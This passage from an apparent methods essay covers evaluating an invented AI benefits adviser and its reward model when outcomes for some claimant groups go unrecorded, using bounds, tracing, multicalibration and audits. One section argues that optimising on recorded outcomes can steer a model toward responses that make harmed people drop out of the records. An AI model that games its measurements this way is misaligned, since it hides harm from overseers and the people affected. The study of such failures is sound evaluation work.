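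If the predictions and the weights are both slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so a 10% error in each leaves an error of only about 1%. This makes the method a good default for weighting on many traits. But it protects only against a badly fitted model. Both use the same traits, and neither can account for people who left the records because they were harmed.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing

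An operator who does not trust the missing-at-random assumption can calculate the best and worst cases. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, set out the method for randomised experiments. When the outcome is either harm or no harm, the lowest possible rate assumes that none of the missing people came to harm, and the highest assumes that all of them did:

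c × h ≤ true harm rate ≤ c × h + (1 − c)

where c is the capture rate and h the harm rate among people in the records. For group B under the new policy, the lower limit is 0.3 × 16% = 4.8% and the upper limit is 4.8% + 70% = 74.8%. The largest possible rise assumes that everyone missing under the new policy lost the benefit and nobody missing under the old policy did.

| | Old policy | New policy | Change, in percentage points |
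|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9.0% to 19.0% | 7.2% to 17.2% | −11.8 to +8.2 |
| Group B | 3.0% to 73.0% | 4.8% to 74.8% | −68.2 to +71.8 |

The range for the change is as wide as the missing shares in the two arms added together, which is 140 percentage points for group B. Enrolling more claimants would not narrow it. Even group A's 90% capture rate is too low to show whether harm rose or fell. For the bounds to prove a rise from 10% to 16%, both arms would need a capture rate above 94%.

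These limits apply to the effect of assigning people to a policy. According to *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020), the effect of using the adviser may fall outside these limits if some claimants never use it or switch to the other version.

Trimming bounds are narrower because they cover only people whose outcomes would be recorded whichever policy applied. They usually assume that the new policy moves everyone's chance of being recorded in the same direction. In the case where harmed people disappear, the records contain 600 members of group B in the old arm and 552 in the new arm. The operator removes 48 people from the old arm to equalise the numbers. If all 48 were harmed, 12 harms remain among 552 people (2.2%), and if none were, 60 remain (10.9%). The new arm's harm rate is 8.7%, so the change lies between −2.2 and +6.5 percentage points.

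*Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* describes how to use recorded traits to narrow the range further. For the adviser, though, trimming estimates the wrong quantity, since it covers at most 28% of group B and leaves out anyone who disappeared because the new policy harmed them.

### Limiting how different the missing people can be

Most operators will think that missing people may differ from recorded ones, but not that all of them might have lost the benefit. A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as the allowed difference grows. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the true rate among people with given traits as

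true rate = rate in the records + missing share × δ

where δ is the harm rate among missing people minus the rate among recorded people. Setting δ to zero gives the missing-at-random answer, and leaving it unlimited gives the worst-case bounds. One of their ways to limit δ is to assume that the rate among missing people lies between two multiples of the recorded rate. For group B, limits of half and twice the recorded rate give the following results:

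| Harm rate among missing members of group B | Old policy | New policy | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the records | 10% | 16% | +6 |
| Half to twice as high, with the same multiple in both arms | 6.5% to 17% | 10.4% to 27.2% | +3.9 to +10.2 |
| Half to twice as high, with any multiple in each arm | 6.5% to 17% | 10.4% to 27.2% | −6.6 to +20.7 |
| Anything | 3% to 73% | 4.8% to 74.8% | −68.2 to +71.8 |

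The second and third rows allow the same rates in each arm but lead to different conclusions. If people with unrecorded outcomes differ from recorded people in the same way under both policies, the new policy is harmful at any multiple. The finding of harm is in doubt only if the new policy changed whose outcomes go unrecorded. Because the operator assigned people at random, any such difference between the arms must come from the policy or from chance.

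The operator can also report the break-even point, which Rambachan and colleagues call the "breakdown" level. If the multiple can vary separately in each arm between 1/Γ and Γ, the smallest possible change is 1.8 + 11.2/Γ − 7Γ points, which reaches zero at Γ = 1.4. For the new policy to have done no harm, missing people would have to be 1.4 times as likely as recorded people to lose the benefit under the old policy, and 1/1.4 (about 0.71) times as likely under the new one. The operator can then consider whether there is any reason to expect that pattern.

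Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank knew about defaults only for the third of applications that became loans, 2.0% of which defaulted within five months. The team built one risk score from these loans alone and a second that allowed for other applicants being up to twice as likely to default. If the bank funded only the least risky third, switching from the first score to the second would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The first score also appeared to be more accurate for people with higher incomes, and the team calculated how different the applicants with missing outcomes would have to be for that gap to disappear.

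Choosing the limits is the hard part, but an early outcome that the operator has for everyone can help, such as whether the review form arrived on time. In the earlier example, 32% of group B's forms were late under the new policy, and half of those people lost the benefit. Form lateness therefore did not match benefit loss for 16% of people. If the mismatch is also 16% among people whose outcomes are missing, their harm rate must lie within 16 percentage points of their late-form rate. If 32% of their forms were also late, their harm rate would be between 16% and 48%, compared with 0% to 100% without the forms.

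Earlier studies of people whose outcomes were missing can also suggest limits, but the operator should not copy a figure from a service that records a different share of outcomes. *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* draws on 15 studies in which researchers searched for patients who had dropped out of HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. The death rate among lost patients was lower in programmes that had lost more of them. This is probably because when a clinic loses few patients, most of them have died, whereas larger losses also include people who have moved or changed clinics.

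### Tracing a random sample

Instead of debating δ, the operator can measure it by drawing a random sample of the missing people and finding out what happened to them. Statisticians call this double sampling. Coppock and colleagues trace its use for this purpose to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, who proposed posting a cheap survey to everyone and then interviewing a random sample of those who had not replied. The estimate is

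harm rate = share in the records × their harm rate + missing share × harm rate among those traced

Suppose the operator traces 200 of the 1,400 missing members of group B in each arm and finds all of them. If they resemble the people in the records, 32 will have lost the benefit under the new policy and 20 under the old. The estimated rates are 16% and 10%, a rise of 6 points. The 95% margin of error is

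1.96 × √(0.3² × 0.2244/600 + 0.7² × 0.2244/200) ≈ 4.7 points

where 0.2244 is 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90. The interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points, so the operator can conclude that harm rose.

Tracing also works when people go missing from the records because they were harmed. In the case where weighting gave 8.7%, 272 of the 1,448 missing people had lost the benefit. A random sample of 200 missing people would include about 38 who had lost it, or 18.8%, and the estimate becomes 2.4% + 0.724 × 18.8% = 16%.

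HIV programmes have used this method because clinics often do not hear about the deaths of patients who stop coming. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covers 165,464 adults on treatment in four provinces of Zambia, 28,111 of whom were more than 90 days late for an appointment. Health workers searched for a random sample of 2,892 of the late patients through records, phone calls and visits, and found out whether 2,163 of them were alive or dead. About 17% had died. Correcting for these missing deaths raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. The size of the correction varied by province. Among patients new to treatment, corrected death rates were between three and nine times the recorded rates.

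The people traced have to represent everyone else who is missing. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* describes a programme in western Kenya where recorded one-year mortality was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%. But the workers had learned the fate of only 621 of 3,624 missing patients, and adjusting for the rest raised the estimate to 9.2%. An operator that only adds each traced loss to its database will underestimate losses in the same way.

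A phone call or a short survey may be enough to learn a missing outcome, and in health care a researcher can sometimes find it in the patient's notes, as *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests. If tracing cost $50 a person, tracing 200 people in each arm would cost $20,000. Tracing all 2,800 would cost $140,000 and reduce the margin of error from 4.7 to 2.1 points. Holmes and colleagues put their list in random order and gave it to clinics in blocks of 25, so that the people traced would still be a random sample if a clinic did not finish.

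As with group membership, the operator should ask people at sign-up for permission to contact them, before the advice can affect who agrees. A call can reveal to others in the household that a person claims a benefit, so the operator needs rules about what callers may say and, ideally, an outside ethics review, as the Zambian study had. Anyone who refuses stays in the sample with their outcome marked as missing, because replacing them with someone more willing would bring back the bias that tracing is meant to reduce.

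Callers also have to ask about the right date. Coppock and colleagues call the necessary assumption outcome stability, which means that a person's outcome must be the same whether the operator learns it from the first source or from tracing. A claimant who lost the benefit in month five and won it back in month eight may tell a caller in month nine that everything is fine. The caller should ask about the claimant's status on the six-month date and, where possible, ask to see the decision letter.

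### People the tracers cannot find

The tracers in Zambia could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the sample, and at some clinics the share was almost half. Those people may be the worst off. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* reports on a smaller HIV programme that had lost track of 68 of its 410 patients. Tracing showed that 40 of the 68 had died. The 22 whom nobody could find had been much sicker when they started treatment, with a median of 37 CD4 immune cells per cubic millimetre of blood, compared with 98 among patients known to be alive and in care.

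The way researchers look for missing people may also affect the outcomes they find. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* compares two ways of following up young HIV patients in southern Africa. Researchers who traced missing patients found higher mortality among them than among patients still in care, while those who linked missing patients' records to a health database found lower mortality. The two methods covered different countries and ages, so differences between the patients may explain part of the contrast.

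Coppock and colleagues apply worst-case bounds only to the people whom tracing fails to find. Suppose the adviser's operator finds 150 of the 200 people in each arm, and those 150 lost the benefit at the same rates as people in the records. The share of group B with unknown outcomes falls from 70% to 17.5%, and the bounds on the change narrow from 140 points wide to 35, from about −12.5 to +22.5, which still includes zero. If the operator also assumes that the people it could not find were between half and twice as likely to lose the benefit as those it did find, the rise lies between 2.9 and 9.7 points. Before tracing, the same assumption allowed anything from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 20.7. These limits leave out chance variation, so the operator would have to trace more than 200 people per arm to be confident of the 2.9-point lower limit.

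### New populations and competing prediction rules

Two papers from 2026 extend these methods to harder comparisons. Ulichney and Coston consider a model that moves to a new population when its original data already have missing outcomes. The weight for each recorded person becomes a product:

weight = (share of such people in the new population / share in the old one) × 1/π(X)

Suppose the adviser's new policy moves to a region where half the claimants, rather than a fifth, belong to group B. Each recorded member of group A now has a weight of (0.5/0.8)/0.9 ≈ 0.69, and each recorded member of group B has a weight of (0.5/0.2)/0.3 ≈ 8.3. After weighting, the 576 recorded harms in group A count as 400 and the 96 in group B count as 800, so the operator should expect a harm rate of 12% in the new region.

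Ulichney and Coston use a doubly robust version of this to estimate how inaccurate a prediction model will be in a new hospital. They tested it on records from American intensive care units, training models at one hospital and evaluating them for three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real patients but simulated the outcomes, making older patients more likely to be ill and less likely to have a recorded result. Their method had the least bias in all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for missing outcomes or only for the change in population often gave misleading estimates.

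The team then used real laboratory results, which existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. At two hospitals, correcting only for missing outcomes gave much lower error estimates for a marker of heart failure than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows the untested patients' results, so this experiment shows that the choice of method matters but not which estimate is right. In further simulations, an unrecorded factor that influenced both testing and illness made every method increasingly biased.

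The method also assumes that people with the same traits have the same outcomes in both places. That may be reasonable when an unchanged policy moves to a new region, but not when the policy is newly trained, because a new policy is supposed to change outcomes. With a new policy, the operator still needs fresh outcomes and the mean residual test.

Liu, Molinari and Velez ask when an operator can be sure that one prediction rule is better than another without assuming anything about missing outcomes. If an old rule and a new rule both predict which claimants will lose the benefit under the same policy, missing outcomes don't affect the comparison wherever the rules agree, because both are right or both are wrong. The worst case for the new rule is that the old rule was right about every claimant with a missing outcome on whom the two disagree.

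Suppose the rules disagree about 100 people in group A, and the records cover 90 of them. The new rule is right about 60 of those 90 and the old rule about 30. Even if the old rule is right about all 10 missing people, the new rule is still right more often, by 60 to 40. In group B, the records would cover only about 30 of 100 such people, so the new rule could be right about all 30 and still be right less often overall. We can be certain which rule is right more often only if the records cover more than half of the people on whom the rules disagree.

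The paper shows how to find the rule with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy for both groups, among rules that do not widen the gap between the shares of each group flagged. It is a theoretical draft from October 2026, and applications to data are still in progress. The shortcut also does not apply to the adviser's experiment, because the two arms contain different people whose missing outcomes do not cancel.

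### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| The operator chose at random whose outcomes to collect, and obtained them all | Weighting by the known probabilities |
| Recorded traits explain most of who is missing, and harm probably does not | Doubly robust estimation, with a sensitivity analysis |
| Harm may drive people out of the records, but the operator can contact them | Tracing, with bounds for those not found |
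| Harm may drive people out, and the operator cannot contact them | Sensitivity analysis that reports the break-even point |
| Almost nobody is missing, or the effect is very large | Worst-case bounds |

An operator can use different remedies for different groups. If missing people in group A are between half and twice as likely to lose the benefit as recorded people, and the ratio can differ between arms, the new policy lowers the share of group A who lose it by 0.7 to 3.4 points. The policy helps group A across that whole range, so the operator can skip tracing there and spend the whole tracing budget on group B.

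## Whether an outcome check can find harm to unrecorded groups

An outcome check can find harm to a poorly recorded group if the operator knows who belongs to the group and its recorded members are typical of its unrecorded ones. If the operator does not know who belongs, the check may still work when the harm is linked to a recorded trait, such as how often people move. If neither condition holds, the check will not find the harm, however many records it uses.

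### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose the calibration function for the invented benefits adviser predicts a 9.6% loss rate for every claimant under the new policy. That is the true overall rate, but the true rates are 8% in group A and 16% in group B. The average residuals, actual minus predicted, are

- Group A: 8 − 9.6 = −1.6 points
- Group B: 16 − 9.6 = +6.4 points
- All claimants: 0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.2 × 6.4 = 0

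The mean residual test would usually pass this function, however many outcomes the operator collected. If the operator uses only the people in the records, 7,200 from group A and 600 from group B, the average becomes

(7,200 × (−1.6) + 600 × 6.4) / 7,800 ≈ −1.0 points

This is about three standard errors below zero, so the test now fails, but in the wrong direction, because it makes the reward model look too pessimistic about the new policy. An operator who responded by lowering everyone's predicted rate to 8.6% would increase the error for group B from 6.4 to 7.4 percentage points.

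*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) found errors that cancel in this way in real data. The paper studied a program that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. For one set of answers about computer security, the program's average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so it seemed well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the program's average confidence was about 76% for both groups.

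### What happens when recorded outcomes guide training

An operator might also use recorded outcomes to choose policies or train a new reward model. If the operator counts a missing record as no harm, each group's weight is its share of claimants times its capture rate, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for group A and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for group B.

true change in harm = 0.8 × change in A + 0.2 × change in B

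recorded change in harm = 0.72 × change in A + 0.06 × change in B

A change that cuts harm in group A by 1 point does more harm than good if it raises harm in group B by more than 4 points, but recorded harm rises only if the increase in group B exceeds 12 points. Leaving out people with unrecorded outcomes, instead of counting them as unharmed, doesn't help, because the records still contain 12 people from group A for each person from group B.

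The gap matters most when the operator chooses among several policies:

| | Change in A | Change in B | True overall change | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | −1 | +2 | −0.4 | −0.60 |
| Policy 2 | −2 | +10 | +0.4 | −0.84 |
| Policy 3 | −1 | +13 | +1.8 | +0.06 |

Policy 2 looks better in the records, although it increases total harm and policy 1 reduces it. Training repeats this kind of choice many times, so it can steadily shift harm towards people whose outcomes go unrecorded. Training may also favour responses that cause harmed people to drop out of the records.

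Statisticians can introduce a similar imbalance on purpose. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects*, estimate how a treatment's long-term effect varies between people. Their estimates become unstable for kinds of people whose long-term outcomes are rarely observed, so they give those people less weight. They prove that the best possible fit still recovers the right effect for each kind of person, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the differences. If the adviser's operator weighted people by capture rate and fitted a single effect for everyone, it would get the same misleading 1.4-point fall in harm that a plain average of the records gives.

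Requiring equal treatment is not a reliable remedy either. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that must lend to two groups at the same rate. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying would lose 10 points on average (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100). If the bank meets the requirement by lending to more such people in the disadvantaged group, the group's average score falls. The paper shows that the rule can raise a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on the circumstances. Similarly, the adviser's operator could give both groups the same average reward score and still not know whether group B was better off.

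### Two situations with the same records

Suppose the recorded members of group B lose the benefit at the same 10% rate under both policies, so the records of the new policy contain 60 losses among 600 people. The other 1,400 members of the group could be in either of these situations:

| Group B, new policy | No added harm | Harm only to unrecorded people |
|---|---|---|
| Losses among the 600 recorded | 60 | 60 |
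| Losses among the 1,400 unrecorded | 140 | 260 |
| True harm rate | 10% | 16% |
| What the operator sees | 60 of 600 | 60 of 600 |

Any test the operator runs is a calculation on the records. If the records are the same in both situations, so is the result. When chance affects who enters the records, the argument applies to probabilities:

P(alarm | harm to unrecorded people) = P(alarm | no added harm)

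Different rates of harm to people whose outcomes go unrecorded are compatible with exactly the same data, so statisticians call the harm rate unidentified. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would therefore detect this harm only 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random, and a larger experiment wouldn't change this.

The operator can tell the two situations apart only with an assumption that links unrecorded people to recorded ones or with new information about the unrecorded people. The assumption can be reasonable, but the operator cannot confirm it from these records.

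### When the operator knows who is in the group

The easiest case is a group that the operator can identify but whose outcomes are poorly recorded. The operator can run a separate mean residual test for each group, as Landesberg and Narayan recommend for segments of users.

With 600 outcomes from group B, the average residual of +6.4 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test would almost certainly detect the error. In this experiment, about 260 outcomes (a capture rate of 13%) would give an 80% chance of detecting it, provided the recorded members were typical of the group.

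Testing many groups separately can become unwieldy, especially when they overlap. Multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced, requires predictions to be right on average within every group on a list, at each predicted level. Fedorova and colleagues measure the error for a group g as

K(g) = sum over predicted rates v of P(v | g) × (v − actual rate in g at that prediction)²

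One standard algorithm corrects the predictions one at a time. For each combination of group and predicted rate, it multiplies the share of people in that combination by the squared error. It finds the combination with the largest result, replaces that prediction with the actual rate, and repeats. With full records, the adviser's results would be 0.2 × 0.064² ≈ 0.0008 for group B and 0.8 × 0.016² ≈ 0.0002 for group A. The algorithm would therefore first change group B's prediction from 9.6% to 16%, and then group A's to 8%.

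The usual definition is more lenient towards small groups. It requires K(g) to be at most α divided by the group's share of the data, where the operator chooses the tolerance α. If α is 0.001, the limit for group B is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, which allows an error of 7.1 points, so the 6.4-point error would pass. If the operator measures group sizes from the records, group B's share falls to 7.7% and the allowed error rises to 11.4 points. A low capture rate therefore loosens the standard for the group that needs the most attention.

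*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) warns that a small subgroup can look accurate on a measure that depends on its size. It also reports a measure that divides by each subgroup's size and takes the worst result. The adviser's operator should do the same, or set a limit in percentage points for each group.

Multicalibration can also help with people whose outcomes are missing. In the earlier case, the records covered 60% of group B's settled members and 20% of its frequent movers. A function calibrated only for group B as a whole would predict a 12% loss rate, while one also calibrated for housing within the group would predict 4% for settled members and 20% for frequent movers. Averaging these two predictions over all 2,000 members gives the correct rate of 16%, without the operator having to estimate the capture rates.

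The general result, called universal adaptability, is that a prediction function fitted on one population can give nearly unbiased averages for a broad range of other populations, even if nobody knew in advance how they would differ (*Multi-CATE*, 2024). *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that such functions often match or outperform reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

The conditions in *HappyMap* (2023) are that people with the same recorded traits have the same average outcome in both populations, and that the weights that would make one population match the other belong to the class of functions used in the calibration. If the two populations are recorded and unrecorded people, the first condition is the missing-at-random assumption again. Multicalibration makes better use of that assumption but gives no protection if harm itself causes people's outcomes to go unrecorded.

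Sometimes the operator knows the group of only some claimants. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends comparing the effect of missing group labels with the changes from retraining the same model with a different random seed. Without this baseline, an auditor may blame missing labels for random variation between training runs.

### When other traits give the group away

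Suppose the operator has no record of who belongs to group B but knows how often people move. As before, 4% of settled people and 20% of frequent movers lose the benefit under the new policy, compared with 10% of each under the old policy. The records cover 2,250 frequent movers in each arm, 1,800 from group A and 450 from group B. If these movers are typical, the operator sees the loss rate among frequent movers double from 10% to 20%.

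The operator has found the harm without knowing that group B exists. This works mainly because group A's frequent movers suffer the same harm and usually appear in the records.

The search fails if the harm affects only group B. Suppose housing makes no difference, and 8% of everyone in group A and 16% of everyone in group B lose the benefit. The rate among recorded frequent movers is then

(1,800 × 8% + 450 × 16%) / 2,250 = 9.6%

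This is slightly better than the old policy's 10%, although the true rate among all frequent movers has risen to 11.4%. The check misses the harm to the other frequent movers because it includes well-recorded people from group A.

An operator may not think of housing at all. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, observe that practitioners often struggle to list the relevant groups by hand. Their method, MCGrad (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), does not require such a list. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses MCGrad to correct language models that compare pairs of responses. The method searches the features of each pair for groups where the model's confidence is wrong. In almost every comparison, MCGrad produced more accurate judgments and smaller errors within groups than the other corrections tested.

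A correction for one set of groups can also help others. When Fedorova and colleagues corrected their predictor using only features of the model's reasoning, its calibration across topics also improved. Adding these features to a correction by topic reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. But the researchers knew whether each answer was correct, so their results do not show how well this works when outcomes are missing.

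Another approach looks for the worst-served part of the population without naming any groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose a minimum share α of the population and a set of recorded traits Z, and calculate

worst-case loss = average of E[loss | Z] over the share α of people for whom it is highest

In the adviser's case, frequent movers are 35% of all claimants. If the loss is defined as losing the benefit, Z is housing and α is 20%, the worst-case loss rate is 20%, compared with an average of 9.6%. The operator should calculate the worst-case rate under both policies, because a high rate in one part of the population may have existed under the earlier policy.

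Li and colleagues tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,788 patients. The error for the worst-served 5% was up to six times the average. They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. These models had similar average accuracy on images taken before 2014, but a model built on CLIP, which had learned from pairs of images and text, scored best on the worst-case measure. It correctly classified 38% of the images of Africa from 2016 to 2018, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. The model with the lowest average loss on the earlier images was among those that scored 31%.

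These results are good evidence that averages can lead to the wrong choice. But the method estimates the loss for each kind of person from recorded outcomes, and the warfarin data left out patients with missing information. If a kind of person rarely appears in the records, the method extrapolates their loss from other kinds of people.

An operator might instead guess who belongs to group B from traits such as name and address. American lenders often have no alternative, because the law forbids them to collect data on race for most loans other than mortgages. A US regulator used such guesses in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that this kind of data can usually determine only a range for the difference between groups, not its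 exact value.

Suppose the operator knows everyone's outcome and whether they move often. A separate survey shows only that 1,500 of the 3,500 frequent movers and 500 of the 6,500 settled people belong to group B. Under the new policy, 700 frequent movers and 260 settled people lost the benefit. Anywhere from none to all of these 960 people could be among group B's 2,000 members, so the group's loss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 48%.

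Better proxies for group membership narrow the range. If 900 of a district's 1,000 claimants belong to group B and 160 claimants lost the benefit, at least 60 of those 160 must belong to group B, because only 100 claimants are outside it. The group's loss rate in that district is then between 6.7% and 17.8%. Missing outcomes would widen both ranges.

### When the records do not reveal the group

Some groups have neither a label nor a recorded trait that can serve as a proxy. For example, the adviser's operator may not know who has trouble reading official letters, and those people may be the least likely to appear in the benefits office's file. The argument about identical records then applies in full, and the operator has to look for new information.

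*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more cautious way to use surrogates, but it does not fill this gap. The method allows for many possible relationships between a person's outcomes under two treatments and uses the surrogate in the way that performs best in the worst case. If the data are compatible with a surrogate that points the wrong way, the method gives the surrogate little or no weight. Applying the result to a new population requires assuming that people with the same baseline traits have the same pattern of surrogates and outcomes.

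That assumption could be wrong for unrecorded people. In the earlier example, the method predicted a 16% loss rate for group B from its 32% share of late forms, assuming that half of people with late forms lose the benefit. If 80% of unrecorded people with late forms lost it, their true loss rate would be 25.6%, and the method would not detect the difference.

**Incident reports** can bring in people whom the operator does not follow. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose testing whether a group makes up more of the reports about a system than of the people who use it. If its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and it reports harm at most b times as readily as average, then

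group's harm rate / overall harm rate ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for instance, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

The researchers replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. A test that allows for repeated looks at the data, with β set at 2, would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after only 61 reports, although the researchers already knew which illness to look for. They could not test for differences by race because the reports did not record it.

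They also simulated complaints about refused mortgages, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. At β = 1.2, the same test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports to flag a first group, depending on who complained. People in the flagged groups were refused loans despite healthy finances about 1.65 to 1.7 times as often as average. At β = 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A faster test sometimes did badly. When β was 1.6 and people with weaker finances complained more, the first groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

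The method can miss a group that rarely complains. Suppose claimants report wrongful losses to the adviser's operator at the same rates at which the records capture those losses, 90% in group A and 30% in group B. The operator would receive 576 reports from group A and 96 from group B. Group B makes up 20% of claimants but 14% of reports, so the test would not flag it, even though its harm rate is 1.67 times the average. Its share of reports would exceed its share of claimants only if its harmed members reported at more than 60% of the average reporting rate for harmed claimants.

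Individual reports can still be useful when the statistics don't help. Ninety-six descriptions of lost letters and missed deadlines could show the operator what went wrong and suggest a trait worth recording. If some people neither appear in the records nor report problems, the operator has to contact a random sample of those with missing outcomes.

Audits of the reward model need no outcome data, so developers can run them before launch. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 pairs of responses from RewardBench, used rules to translate the prompts and responses into this variety, and checked whether each reward model still gave the better response a higher score.

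Accuracy fell for all 17 reward models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a user asked for help interpreting a blood test. The reward model preferred a response that advised seeing a professional when the text was in standard English, but in the translated version it preferred one that eagerly offered to interpret the results.

The audit depends on translation not changing which response is better, and unnatural wording may explain part of the drop. In a separate test of the translated responses, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to the standard English versions. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six significantly favoured standard English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. The language in those pairs was more natural, but the task was also different,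 because most of the texts were social media posts without prompts. Mire and colleagues conclude that the evidence from human-written text is mixed.

Differences in average scores are harder to interpret than differences in accuracy. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average scores across eight demographic groups and found significant differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs for every reward model. But a significant difference can be small, and scores can differ without being wrong. An audit is more informative when it tests cases where the right answer is known.

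The adviser's operator could build such a test from the review letter, where the reward model scored the short response 0.8 higher than the long one. The operator could add "I am moving between friends' homes" to the claimant's message and score both responses again. If the short response still led by 0.8, the added fact would have had no effect on the gap, though it should reverse the ranking. Someone has to think of this case first and know that the long response serves the claimant better. The audit also can't measure how many people the fault would harm.

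### Are outcomes still better than ratings for these groups?

Even a poor outcome check arguably helps such groups more than ratings do. Raters saw nothing wrong with the short answer to the review letter, and a million more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. If the 600 people in group B with recorded outcomes were typical of the group, their outcomes would reveal it clearly.

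Ratings also leave people out, and these omissions are harder to measure. Mire and colleagues note that the people who provide preference data often do not represent a system's users, and that developers publish little about who these people are. An operator who follows outcomes can at least count the people whose outcomes are missing, calculate how much harm they might have suffered, and try to contact them. When a rating is made before anyone acts on the advice, there is no outcome yet to recover.

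The opposing argument is that an outcome check may do the most damage when people trust it. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new policy seriously harms an unrecorded group. It believes that its check would catch such harm 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If the policy passes, the operator concludes that the chance of harm has fallen to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

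But if the harm doesn't appear in the records, a harmful policy passes as often as a harmless one, so the chance that a passing policy is harmful is still 20%. The operator may then skip the audit or expert review that could have found the fault. If the operator also uses recorded outcomes to select each new policy, the 20% may rise with each round as harm shifts to people whose outcomes go unrecorded.

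I find the argument for checking against outcomes stronger when a group has a label and a reasonable number of typical records, as group B does in the main example.

 When a group has neither, the argument about false assurance wins, because a pass is no evidence that the group is safe.
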